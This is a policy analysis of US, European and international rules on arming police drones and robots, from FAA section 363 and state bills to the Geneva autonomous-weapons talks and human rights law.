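A dangerous weapon, under a definition borrowed from the criminal code, is anything used to cause death or serious injury, or readily capable of causing it. In its notice on drones that start controlled fires to manage land, the FAA treats the ignition equipment as a dangerous weapon even though nobody intends to hurt anyone with it. Tasers probably qualify too, since people have died after police used them. Pepper gel is harder to classify, and a drone that rams someone may not be carrying a weapon at all.

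It is also unclear whether the rule applies indoors. The FAA regulates the national airspace and has generally treated flights inside buildings as outside its authority, although section 363 makes no exception for them. This may explain how a company can sell schools drones that spray pepper gel. The rule does not cover ground robots, so it would not have affected the Dallas police's use of one in 2016.

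Armed police drones could become legal without a vote in Congress if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved them. The Fraternal Order of Police (2026), a police union, has asked the FAA to use its existing power to authorise drones with "de-escalatory capabilities" for trained officers.

Congress has considered a narrower ban for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard and the immigration and border agencies. Donnelly reports in *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long-range drones* that negotiators added the ban to a spending bill in January 2026 because they worried that the department might put missiles on the Coast Guard's new MQ-9B drones. The first draft would accidentally have stopped the Pentagon from buying combat drones as well, so the House corrected it. The House passed the bill, but the Senate's approval was already in doubt because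 Homeland Security personnel had killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Even as law, the ban would do little about ordinary policing, because it covers long-range drones with "kinetic capabilities" and would not stop an immigration agent from fitting a Taser to a small drone.

### What the De-escalation Drone bills would permit

Some members of Congress want an explicit process for approving police drones with non-lethal weapons. A House bill, the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would reaffirm section 363 and order the FAA to run a pilot programme for these drones. After the trial, the FAA would report to the House and would have to start writing approval rules even if the trial went badly, though it could still refuse individual applications.

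The bill covers only "active shooter" events, in which someone is killing or trying to kill people with guns or explosives and would remain a threat unless police used force immediately. The drone must carry at least one non-lethal weapon, meaning one designed to incapacitate people while minimising deaths and permanent injuries. It may also carry cameras, strobe lights, "targeting sensors" and devices that distract people with intense sound, which the bill treats as accessories. Isaacs and colleagues mention one such sound device, sold by a company that Axon acquired, which fires five bursts at 165 decibels, compared with about 140 for a handgun shot.

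Police already fly camera drones legally every day, and a drone carrying only cameras would not meet the bill's definition. Yet The Droning Company's *National Police Association Endorses the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act* (2026), which supports the bill, describes drones with only non-lethal devices "like cameras and sensors" and suggests that federal law currently keeps most police drones out of the air. The Office of Senator Jim Justice, who introduced a Senate version in 2026, is more direct and gives a Taser as an example of the weapons the drones could carry.

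Justice's version also seems broader. His office mentions hostage-takings as well as shootings, and promises a streamlined approval process for SWAT teams. Including hostage-takings could matter because a hostage-taker who has not shot anyone may still surrender to a negotiator.

The House bill does not mention autonomy. It requires that police "operate" the drone, which suggests a human role, but a police force could be said to operate a drone whose software chose when to fire. The bill would not authorise private companies to use force, since its only provision for them covers manufacturers' tests and demonstrations. Neither version appears to have become law.

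### What states and cities allow

In 2023 Isaacs and colleagues counted 20 states with laws on police drones, most of them about search warrants and only seven about weapons. They found almost no regulation of police ground robots. The count is three years old, but most later activity has been bills that have not passed.

North Dakota's 2015 law forbids police drones with lethal weapons but permits less-lethal ones. The ACLU of Massachusetts reports that the original bill banned all weapons until a lobbyist friendly to police and the drone industry got the wording changed. Because a state can't override the FAA, a North Dakota sheriff who wanted a Taser on a drone would still need federal approval if a Taser counts as a dangerous weapon.

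California lets each city or county decide what police robots may do. World Journal's *警用無人機遍布加州天空 隱私危機掀民怨* reports that AB 481, the 2021 equipment-approval law that prompted San Francisco's robot debate, also covers drones, but that the state has no comprehensive law on how police may use them. San Francisco bans only deadly force by robots, while Oakland's police chose pepper spray instead of live rounds for theirs, according to KTVU's *San Francisco police can't use deadly robots for now*. AB 481's equipment list covers unmanned vehicles that are "remotely piloted", a term that fits today's police robots well but might not fit an autonomous one.

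San Francisco's draft ban on using drones to apply force is not final. World Journal reports that the city's police commission discussed the draft on 14 October 2026 and sent it to labour negotiations.

In 2024, California's legislature passed AB 2681, a bill to ban making, selling or operating armed robots, with no exception for police (Police Magazine, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because police sometimes use remote-controlled robots to deploy less-lethal force against armed people who have barricaded themselves indoors. That reason supports an exemption for remote-controlled robots with less-lethal weapons, but not for robots that carry guns or pick their own targets.

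Where only a police manual forbids weapons, the police can change the rule themselves. New Orleans banned weapons on police drones in February 2024. The New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2026), a revision dated 21 June, allowed them with written approval from the superintendent, the head of the force. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* reports that a local activist group noticed the change and began calling city council members. Within days the police published another version that banned them completely. The department described the June text as an early draft and told 404 Media that it would not arm its drones. The council had just voted 4 to 3 to pay for more drones, after the police assured it that the drones would be unarmed.

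Under the triage policy in the same June document, pilots were to send drones first to calls involving injuries or danger to life, then to calls about property, and then to everything else. The order is sensible, but it doesn't cover how a pilot with one drone should choose between two people who may be dying.

In New York, too, internal policy forbids armed robots, according to the police. In April 2026 CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* reported that Jennifer Gutierrez, a city council member, planned a bill to make the ban permanent. The bill would also forbid using a robot in any way likely to injure someone, but it would not cover drones. Human Rights Watch (2021) praised an earlier, similar New York bill.

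### State bills on armed robots

Massachusetts has the most thorough bill. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would make it a crime, with a minimum of 18 months in jail, to make, sell, possess or operate an armed robot. Robots include drones and machines that act on commands, sensor data or both, so the bill covers autonomous robots. Weapons include anything designed to incapacitate or injure a person, such as chemical irritants.

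The bill has two main exceptions for police, who could use armed robots to dispose of explosives and to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The Daily Hampshire Gazette shortens the second exception to "imminent threats", which makes it sound broader than it is. Under it, officers could blow open a door to reach a hostage, but they could not aim the charge at the hostage-taker. In Dallas, police set off the bomb against a wall but meant it to kill Micah Johnson, so a similar killing would probably be illegal under the bill.

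The bill would also forbid anyone, including police, from using a robot to physically restrain a person. Police would have to report each use of an armed robot, and people could sue over violations and recover their lawyers' fees. The ban leaves a gap by exempting the National Guard, which governors sometimes send to help police during unrest.

The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. It was still with a Senate committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *Relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) gives 31 July as the end of the formal session. The Senate could still pass the bill in an informal session, where a single objection can block it. If it doesn't, supporters will have to try again in 2027. Governing reports that an earlier version, backed by the state's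 ACLU and the robot maker Boston Dynamics, failed in the 2023–24 session.

Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York State bill that covers remote-controlled and autonomous machines but exempts police. The bill, which had reached a Senate committee when the article was written, would impose fines of $25,000 to $100,000. The article also mentions a Montana proposal that would include local police. The New York bill might stop someone from attaching a flamethrower to a robot dog, but it would not resolve the questions about police robots.

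### Permission or a moratorium?

The case for permission begins with the danger to officers. The Fraternal Order of Police points out that officers often go into life-threatening situations with little information or time to prepare, and wants them to be able to send a drone first. Justice's office adds that the drones could protect captives, bystanders and even the suspect. These are good reasons to send a drone, but some of them don't require it to be armed.

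Supporters also lack evidence that arming drones would reduce shootings. World Journal cites a February 2026 study from a criminal law centre at the University of California, Berkeley, which found that police drones shortened response times but found no evidence that they reduced police shootings or use of force. Those results don't settle what armed drones would do. A federal trial could provide better evidence, but it would have to rely largely on exercises, as the tests of the school drones did.

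The Policing Project proposes a moratorium that would forbid police from arming a robot for use against a person, using one in a way likely to injure someone, or using one to threaten anyone physically. Its *Police Robots* defines robots to include both drones and ground machines. Once the moratorium began, a task force with community members could compare products, find out what people in the most affected neighbourhoods think, and decide what safeguards police would need.

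The group argues that having no rules could harm both sides. A badly handled use of an armed robot could turn the public against all police robots, including those that search for missing people. Without regulation, little prevents police from using armed robots now, though opponents may fear that regulating them would legitimise them. This is a persuasive argument for regulating early, whichever rule legislators choose.

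A broad ban can also exclude gentler options. The Policing Project would forbid robots from deliberately obstructing a person's movement, except to protect people during rescues or keep them away from hazards. Read literally, this rule could prevent an unarmed robot from getting in a school shooter's way, a tactic that reduced the number of victims in McClurg's virtual-reality experiment. An exception for attacks in progress would fix this without allowing weapons.

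EFF, the digital-rights group, wants a permanent ban on armed police robots. Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, argues that San Francisco's rule is too narrow. In Guariglia's view, a good law would cover both drones and ground robots, forbid all bodily harm, including from Tasers, pepper spray and ramming, and stop cities from buying armed machines. An earlier EFF post adds that the ban should apply whether a robot is autonomous or remote-controlled. Guariglia also worries that a gunman who shoots at a small drone could hit people fleeing behind it, a risk that demonstrations with stationary dummies don't test.

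Guariglia wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (30 November 2026) that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. This overlooks section 363 and several state laws on drones, but it is close to true for ground robots in most of the country.

The two sides disagree most about whether an exception for emergencies would stay narrow. The history of Tasers makes it reasonable to worry that it would not. But stopping someone who is actively killing people, the supporters' best example, requires only a remote-controlled robot. Legislators could allow that and still forbid machines from deciding to use force, but neither the House bill nor the Massachusetts bill makes this distinction.

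### What manufacturers promise

Without a law, a manufacturer's policy may determine which weapons police can get. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers signed an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The signatories said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. In The Robot Report, Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics describes the letter as also calling on policymakers to prohibit misuse. The company has a commercial reason to want this, since people who fear armed robot dogs may not welcome unarmed ones. But the promise binds only the companies that made it, and Isaacs and colleagues note that another manufacturer, Ghost Robotics, has demonstrated a robot with a firearm.

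Companies can also change their minds. Skydio, which sells drones to many American police forces, wrote in 2020 that it would not put weapons on its drones and would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a June 2026 interview, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had "gotten some things wrong" and that it was not Skydio's place to tell the military what to do with its drones. EFF takes this to mean that Skydio will not restrict any of its customers, which goes further than Bry's words, since he was answering a question about the military. But he also said that people who risk their lives should decide how to use the drones, and police could make the same argument.

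A city that relies on such a promise should write it into the purchase contract. It could then sue the company if a later update added a weapon mount or software for choosing targets.

### What European law restricts

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and imposes strict duties on others, which it calls high-risk. Since February 2025 it has banned software that relies solely on a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. It also bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, police may not rely solely on a match to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone. A patrol robot that detained a woman at a station only because its software matched her face to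 a suspect's would probably break this rule.

The high-risk list includes much of the triage software discussed earlier. It covers AI that sorts emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triages emergency patients. It also covers police software that assesses whether someone will become a victim of crime, as VioGén does, or will offend, as HART did. VioGén may not count as AI under the Act, however, because it uses a fixed formula that does not learn. American police may soon have similar tools. World Journal reports that Bry foresees AI that analyses emergency calls and recommends where to send drones, which would be high-risk in Europe.

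The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them, keep logs and design them so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to recognise automation bias, override the system and stop it. These requirements would help the officer in the supervised version of the car park case. But the Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a triage robot could rank casualties by itself while a medic watched.

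These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, such as sorting emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as some medical devices.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention the use of force. Software that decides when a robot fires a Taser might still qualify as high-risk if it assesses how likely someone is to commit an offence, but might not if it only recognises guns. A program that ranks emergency calls could then have to meet stricter standards than one that fires a weapon, which would be strange. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

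The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 forbids police decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. National law can allow such decisions with safeguards, which must include at least a right to human intervention. That right is useful to someone who wants an officer to review their risk score, but it can't help someone a robot has already shot with a Taser. EU aviation safety law does not apply to police flights, so each country makes its own rules about weapons on police drones.

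Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the country's version of the rule on automated decisions. It generally lets police take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that people can contest them and the decisions don't rely on sensitive data such as race or health. Canada's aviation regulations resemble section 363 but cover more kinds of force. They bar drones from carrying weapons, or any load that could injure people, unless the operator has a special certificate.

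### Where the gaps are

The table compares the main rules and bills as of December 2026.

| Rule | Drones | Ground robots | Less-lethal weapons | Force chosen by a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 363 (in force) | No dangerous weapons unless the FAA agrees | Not covered | Covered if readily capable of causing serious injury | Not mentioned |
| House De-escalation Drone bill (not passed) | Would allow police use in active shootings | Not covered | Would allow them | Not mentioned |
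| North Dakota's drone law (in force) | No lethal weapons | Not covered | Allowed by the state | Not mentioned |
| San Francisco's robot policy (in force) | Separate rules still in draft | No deadly force | Not banned | Not mentioned in the ban |
| Massachusetts bill (passed by one chamber) | Would ban weapons, with exceptions | Would ban weapons, with exceptions | Would ban them | Covered by the ban |
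| EU AI Act (partly in force) | No rule on weapons | No rule on weapons | No rule on weapons | Not mentioned, but limits on decisions from live face matches |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive (in force) | No rule on weapons | No rule on weapons | No rule on weapons | Not mentioned, but limits on fully automated decisions |

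## Do the negotiations on autonomous weapons cover the police?

The negotiations mostly do not cover the police. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on an instrument about them. But the talks concern the law of war, whereas human rights law governs ordinary police operations. The bodies that interpret human rights law have objected to delegating the use of force to machines, though mostly in non-binding documents.

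### A forum built for war

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its protocols deal with particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Convention has 128 member states, including the United States, Russia, China and India. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains. Some governments still prefer this forum because the main military powers belong to it.

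The Convention applies only to armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extended it beyond wars between states to civil wars, but expressly excluded riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". Micah Johnson's attack on the Dallas police was violence of that kind, so the Convention would not have covered the robot that killed him, even if the robot had chosen its own target. The amendment lets members give later protocols a different scope, so they could include police use in a protocol on autonomous weapons if they all agreed.

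### What governments agreed in 2026

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result at a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements define a lethal autonomous weapon system, confirm that the law of war applies to it, require control and human judgement, and include measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

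Several governments had wanted more. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and others insisted on late changes that removed references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a weapon is predictable and explainable. The change that matters most for policing narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war.

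The chair had already deleted a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons because of a problem with its wording. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the report's adoption, some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but the chair thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

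In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument, with 163 states in favour. The General Assembly's resolution from the previous year, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, had only asked the Convention's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The committee works by majority vote, so the states that opposed the new resolution couldn't stop it, but they don't have to negotiate.

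The Convention holds a review conference every five years. The seventh ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with "other possible measures". In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop".

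### Who wants a treaty, and why

Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that nobody has given a convincing reason for new prohibitions. It accepts that humans must control the weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also expects the weapons to reduce some of the harm that the law of war exists to prevent. That could be true of a weapon that identifies tanks more accurately than a tired soldier does, but it is little reason to expect the same of a police robot deciding whether a man in a car park is dangerous.

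The United States also opposes committing to binding rules. It wants experts to work out in more detail how existing law applies, and governments to voluntarily share information about their practices. According to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, both countries prefer national guidelines, and the United States sought flexibility over the exercise of human judgement. Türkiye joined the consensus in September only on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations. India worries that rules could stigmatise new technology or hinder legitimate research.

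Austria, one of seven countries that proposed negotiations before the conference, replies that national guidelines are part of the problem. It argues that if each state interprets the law for itself, standards may conflict and respect for the law as a whole may decline. By September, 70 of the 128 members supported moving to negotiations, a majority but not a consensus. Switzerland, which also wants a binding instrument, would accept a mixture of binding rules and political commitments.

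The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also restrict the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These objects stay military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of schoolchildren by the afternoon.

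The ICRC also warns that police may start to use autonomous weapons that target people if companies develop them. This would probably violate the human rights rules that allow force only as a last resort. The warning is one of the few times an influential participant in the Geneva debate has raised policing directly.

Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign, wants to prohibit the same anti-personnel weapons and any that people can't meaningfully control. With Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, it asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). They argued mainly that the matter is urgent, because armies are already testing and deploying such weapons and rules become harder to agree on once armies depend on them. The same reasoning applies to police, but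 they don't yet depend on such weapons, so legislators still have time to set rules before they do.

### Would the agreed elements reach a police robot?

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the expert group, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. A robot that chose whom to stun with a Taser would fit this definition quite well. Applying four of the draft's provisions to the car park case shows where difficulties arise.

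| Provision in the December 2025 draft | In war | In the car park |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon still counts if a human sets the target's parameters | Covers a drone sent to find tanks | Would cover a robot sent to find people with handguns |
| A weapon still counts if its use doesn't kill | Covers a weapon that only damages vehicles | Would cover the Taser |
| Nobody may use the weapon to attack civilians | Protects people who aren't fighting | Everyone is a civilian, including a real gunman |
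| States should restrict use to military objects | Protects homes and hospitals | There are none |

The experts dropped the last provision before September. If the third provision applied to police, it would prohibit the robot from using any force, even against someone shooting at a crowd. The drafters were writing for the battlefield and can't have meant to settle police law this way.

The definition may also cover some robots that wait for an officer's approval. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. Under that reading, a weapon with an "approve" button might still count as autonomous if its software could also fire without approval. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have chosen from a category within which the machine chooses.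 A robot that fires at one man whom an officer has pointed out may therefore fall outside the definition, whereas one told to stop anyone with a gun would fall inside it. American legislators could use this distinction in their own bills, most of which don't mention who chooses the target.

However good the definition is, the rules attached to it would not bind a police force in peacetime, because the September elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. The new mandate keeps the same focus. Its phrase "other possible measures" might leave room for policing, but governments that removed a general reference to international law are unlikely to add a reference to the police.

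An instrument could still affect policing indirectly. Some armies do police work in territory they occupy, as the Israeli army does in Hebron, and the Convention applies to occupation. If a future version of the Hebron turret chose its own targets, the instrument's rules could cover it, alongside human rights law. Police who join the fighting in a civil war would also have to follow those rules.

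A ban on developing or selling certain weapons would have a larger effect, because companies do both in peacetime. The ICRC's proposed ban covers the development of weapons triggered by a person's presence. If companies couldn't build such weapons for armies, police would have fewer to buy. The loss of the references to design and development therefore matters more for police than it first appears. The deleted paragraph on manufacture would have had less effect than the ICRC's ban, because it covered only weapons that nobody could use in compliance with the law of war. A company could have defended an anti-personnel robot by describing a battlefield where its use would be lawful, and then sold it to the police.

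### Which human rights rules do reach the police?

Human rights law applies in peace as well as war. In *A Hazard to Human Rights*, Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons threaten six rights or principles: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its objections about necessity and last resort concern the right to life, but assembly and privacy raise separate problems.

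At a protest, a robot would have to tell violent people from peaceful ones standing beside them. Human Rights Watch adds that fear of such a machine could keep people at home, particularly under an abusive government. That objection doesn't depend on the robot's accuracy, because people may stay away from a machine that has never made a mistake. The privacy objection is that developing and training these systems would probably require mass surveillance. This seems weaker, since engineers could train some of them on actors or simulated scenes. It is stronger for a robot that identifies suspects by their faces, because many police forces already hold large face databases that they could connect to a weapon.

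General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee's 2019 comment on the right to life, fills part of the gap left by the Geneva talks, because the Committee's objection to autonomous weapons applies "either in times of war or in times of peace". The comment interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which limits killings by police and binds more than 170 countries, including the United States and Russia, whatever happens in Geneva. However, the comment itself isn't binding. The Committee would also accept an autonomous weapon if it conformed with the right to life, and a government could argue that its robot does.

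The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights went further in its General Comment 3 of 2015. Where police use advanced technology, the comment requires officers to remain personally in control of the release of force, in a way that respects each individual's rights. It also calls for meaningful human control over any autonomous selection of human targets. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) highlights another passage, which reads the African Charter as protecting a dignified life and not just life in a narrow sense. The requirement of personal control would rule out full delegation in the car park, but it is less clear that it would rule out the supervised version, in which an officer releases the Taser but knows almost nothing about the man.

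The UN human rights office's non-binding 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons is useful mainly because the Geneva talks pay so little attention to such weapons. It covers batons, chemical irritants, electrical weapons, impact projectiles and others separately, and describes when officers may use each one. For example, officers should generally fire impact projectiles only at the lower abdomen or legs of a violent person, and only to address an imminent threat of injury. An engineer could program the aiming rule fairly easily, but the robot would still have to judge for itself whether the threat was imminent.

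### Tear gas and other weapons with two sets of rules

International law already treats some weapons differently in war and in policing. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its members to use tear gas and other riot control agents as a method of warfare, but allows them to use chemicals for law enforcement, "including domestic riot control".

There are reasons to ban tear gas in war but let police use it. Soldiers in a cloud of gas can't quickly tell tear gas from a nerve agent, and their side may retaliate with something worse. Armies have also used tear gas to drive enemies out of shelter and then shot them. Police at a riot don't face an opponent with chemical weapons, and without tear gas they may use batons or bullets. Similarly, an 1899 declaration banned expanding bullets in war because of the wounds they cause, but many police forces use them because they are less likely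 to pass through a suspect and hit someone else.

With autonomous weapons, by contrast, it would make sense for the rules to be stricter for police than for soldiers. An army can use these weapons against missiles, tanks and radars, sometimes when no human could react quickly enough. Police weapons are almost always for use against people, the targets that worry critics most, and police rarely face threats as fast as a salvo of missiles. Yet in the Geneva talks, armies may get some rules while police get none. The states that negotiated the chemical weapons treaty discussed policing and chose to make an exception for it, whereas a text that doesn't cover the police leaves their powers undecided.

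The chemical treaty also shows what can happen when an exception is vague. In October 2002 armed militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in a gas that made people unconscious and then stormed the building. The gas was much stronger than tear gas, and about 130 hostages died, many because rescuers were slow to treat them. Governments disagreed for years about whether the exception for law enforcement covered such chemicals. The treaty's members finally voted in 2021 that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system was inconsistent with the treaty.

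The survivors and relatives had a remedy sooner under human rights law. In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue badly and giving the hostages inadequate medical help, though it did not condemn the decision to use the gas. The planning was decisive, as in *McCann*, so a court could accept that police had good reason to send in a robot and still hold the state responsible for failing to prepare for the robot's mistakes.

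### One treaty or separate police rules?

Human Rights Watch wants one treaty that applies in all circumstances, including peacetime policing. Amnesty International shows that the treaty's central rule could be simple. Police use weapons almost exclusively on people, so a ban on machines that use sensors to select people and apply force to them would rule out both lethal and less lethal autonomous weapons in policing, without a separate chapter on police law.

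A single ban would also make it harder for weapons to spread from armies to police. American police have already received robots from the military, and a manufacturer with a military product has good reason to look for civilian customers. A city can forbid its own police to buy the product, but it can't stop a company from developing it or selling it to a government that wants to suppress protests. An international ban on production and trade could prevent both, at least in the countries that joined.

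Amnesty goes further and argues that no autonomous weapon could comply with police law. If engineers program the weapon's responses in advance, it can't keep reassessing the situation as an officer must. If it can adapt to subtle changes in someone's behaviour, it becomes unpredictable and nobody meaningfully controls it. The first half is a good objection to a robot with a fixed countdown. The second half would also apply to officers, who adapt too and whose actions nobody can predict exactly. Police chiefs still control them through training, limits and supervision. Similarly, tests could show how often an adaptive robot makes mistakes, even if no one can predict each decision. The argument is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that compliance is impossible.

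The first argument for separate police rules is that the diplomats and military lawyers negotiating in Geneva think in terms of attacks, combatants and military objectives. A treaty in those terms would answer few of the questions that police face. For example, police law has to deal with a robot that detains a woman for twenty minutes or ranks a dying man last for treatment, and neither involves a weapon.

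Adding the police could make agreement even harder. Some governments that would accept limits on weapons of war may regard domestic policing as an internal matter, and under the consensus rule one such government could block the text.

Supporters of a treaty could avoid the consensus rule by moving to the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots has identified as an alternative. Human Rights Watch also wants a forum that decides by voting. In 1997, governments that had failed to get a ban on anti-personnel mines under the Convention negotiated one outside it. That treaty forbids its members to use such mines "under any circumstances", and the same wording in a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover police. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warns against leaving the Convention because competing forums could deepen divisions. The United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty,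 and they could stay out of one on autonomous weapons too.

These arguments support dividing the work between international and national law. A treaty is the right place for a short prohibition on making, selling or using machines that choose people as targets, because only an international rule can restrain the trade in them. National law is better suited to the rest, including when an officer may use a remote-controlled Taser, who investigates afterwards and how a robot should rank casualties. Meanwhile, the UN Human Rights Council could develop the policing standards that the Geneva experts have no mandate to write. Legislators don't have to wait for either body. A state that forbids its police to delegate decisions on force breaks no international rule, and the Geneva experts won't recommend a legal form for their instrument until 2028.
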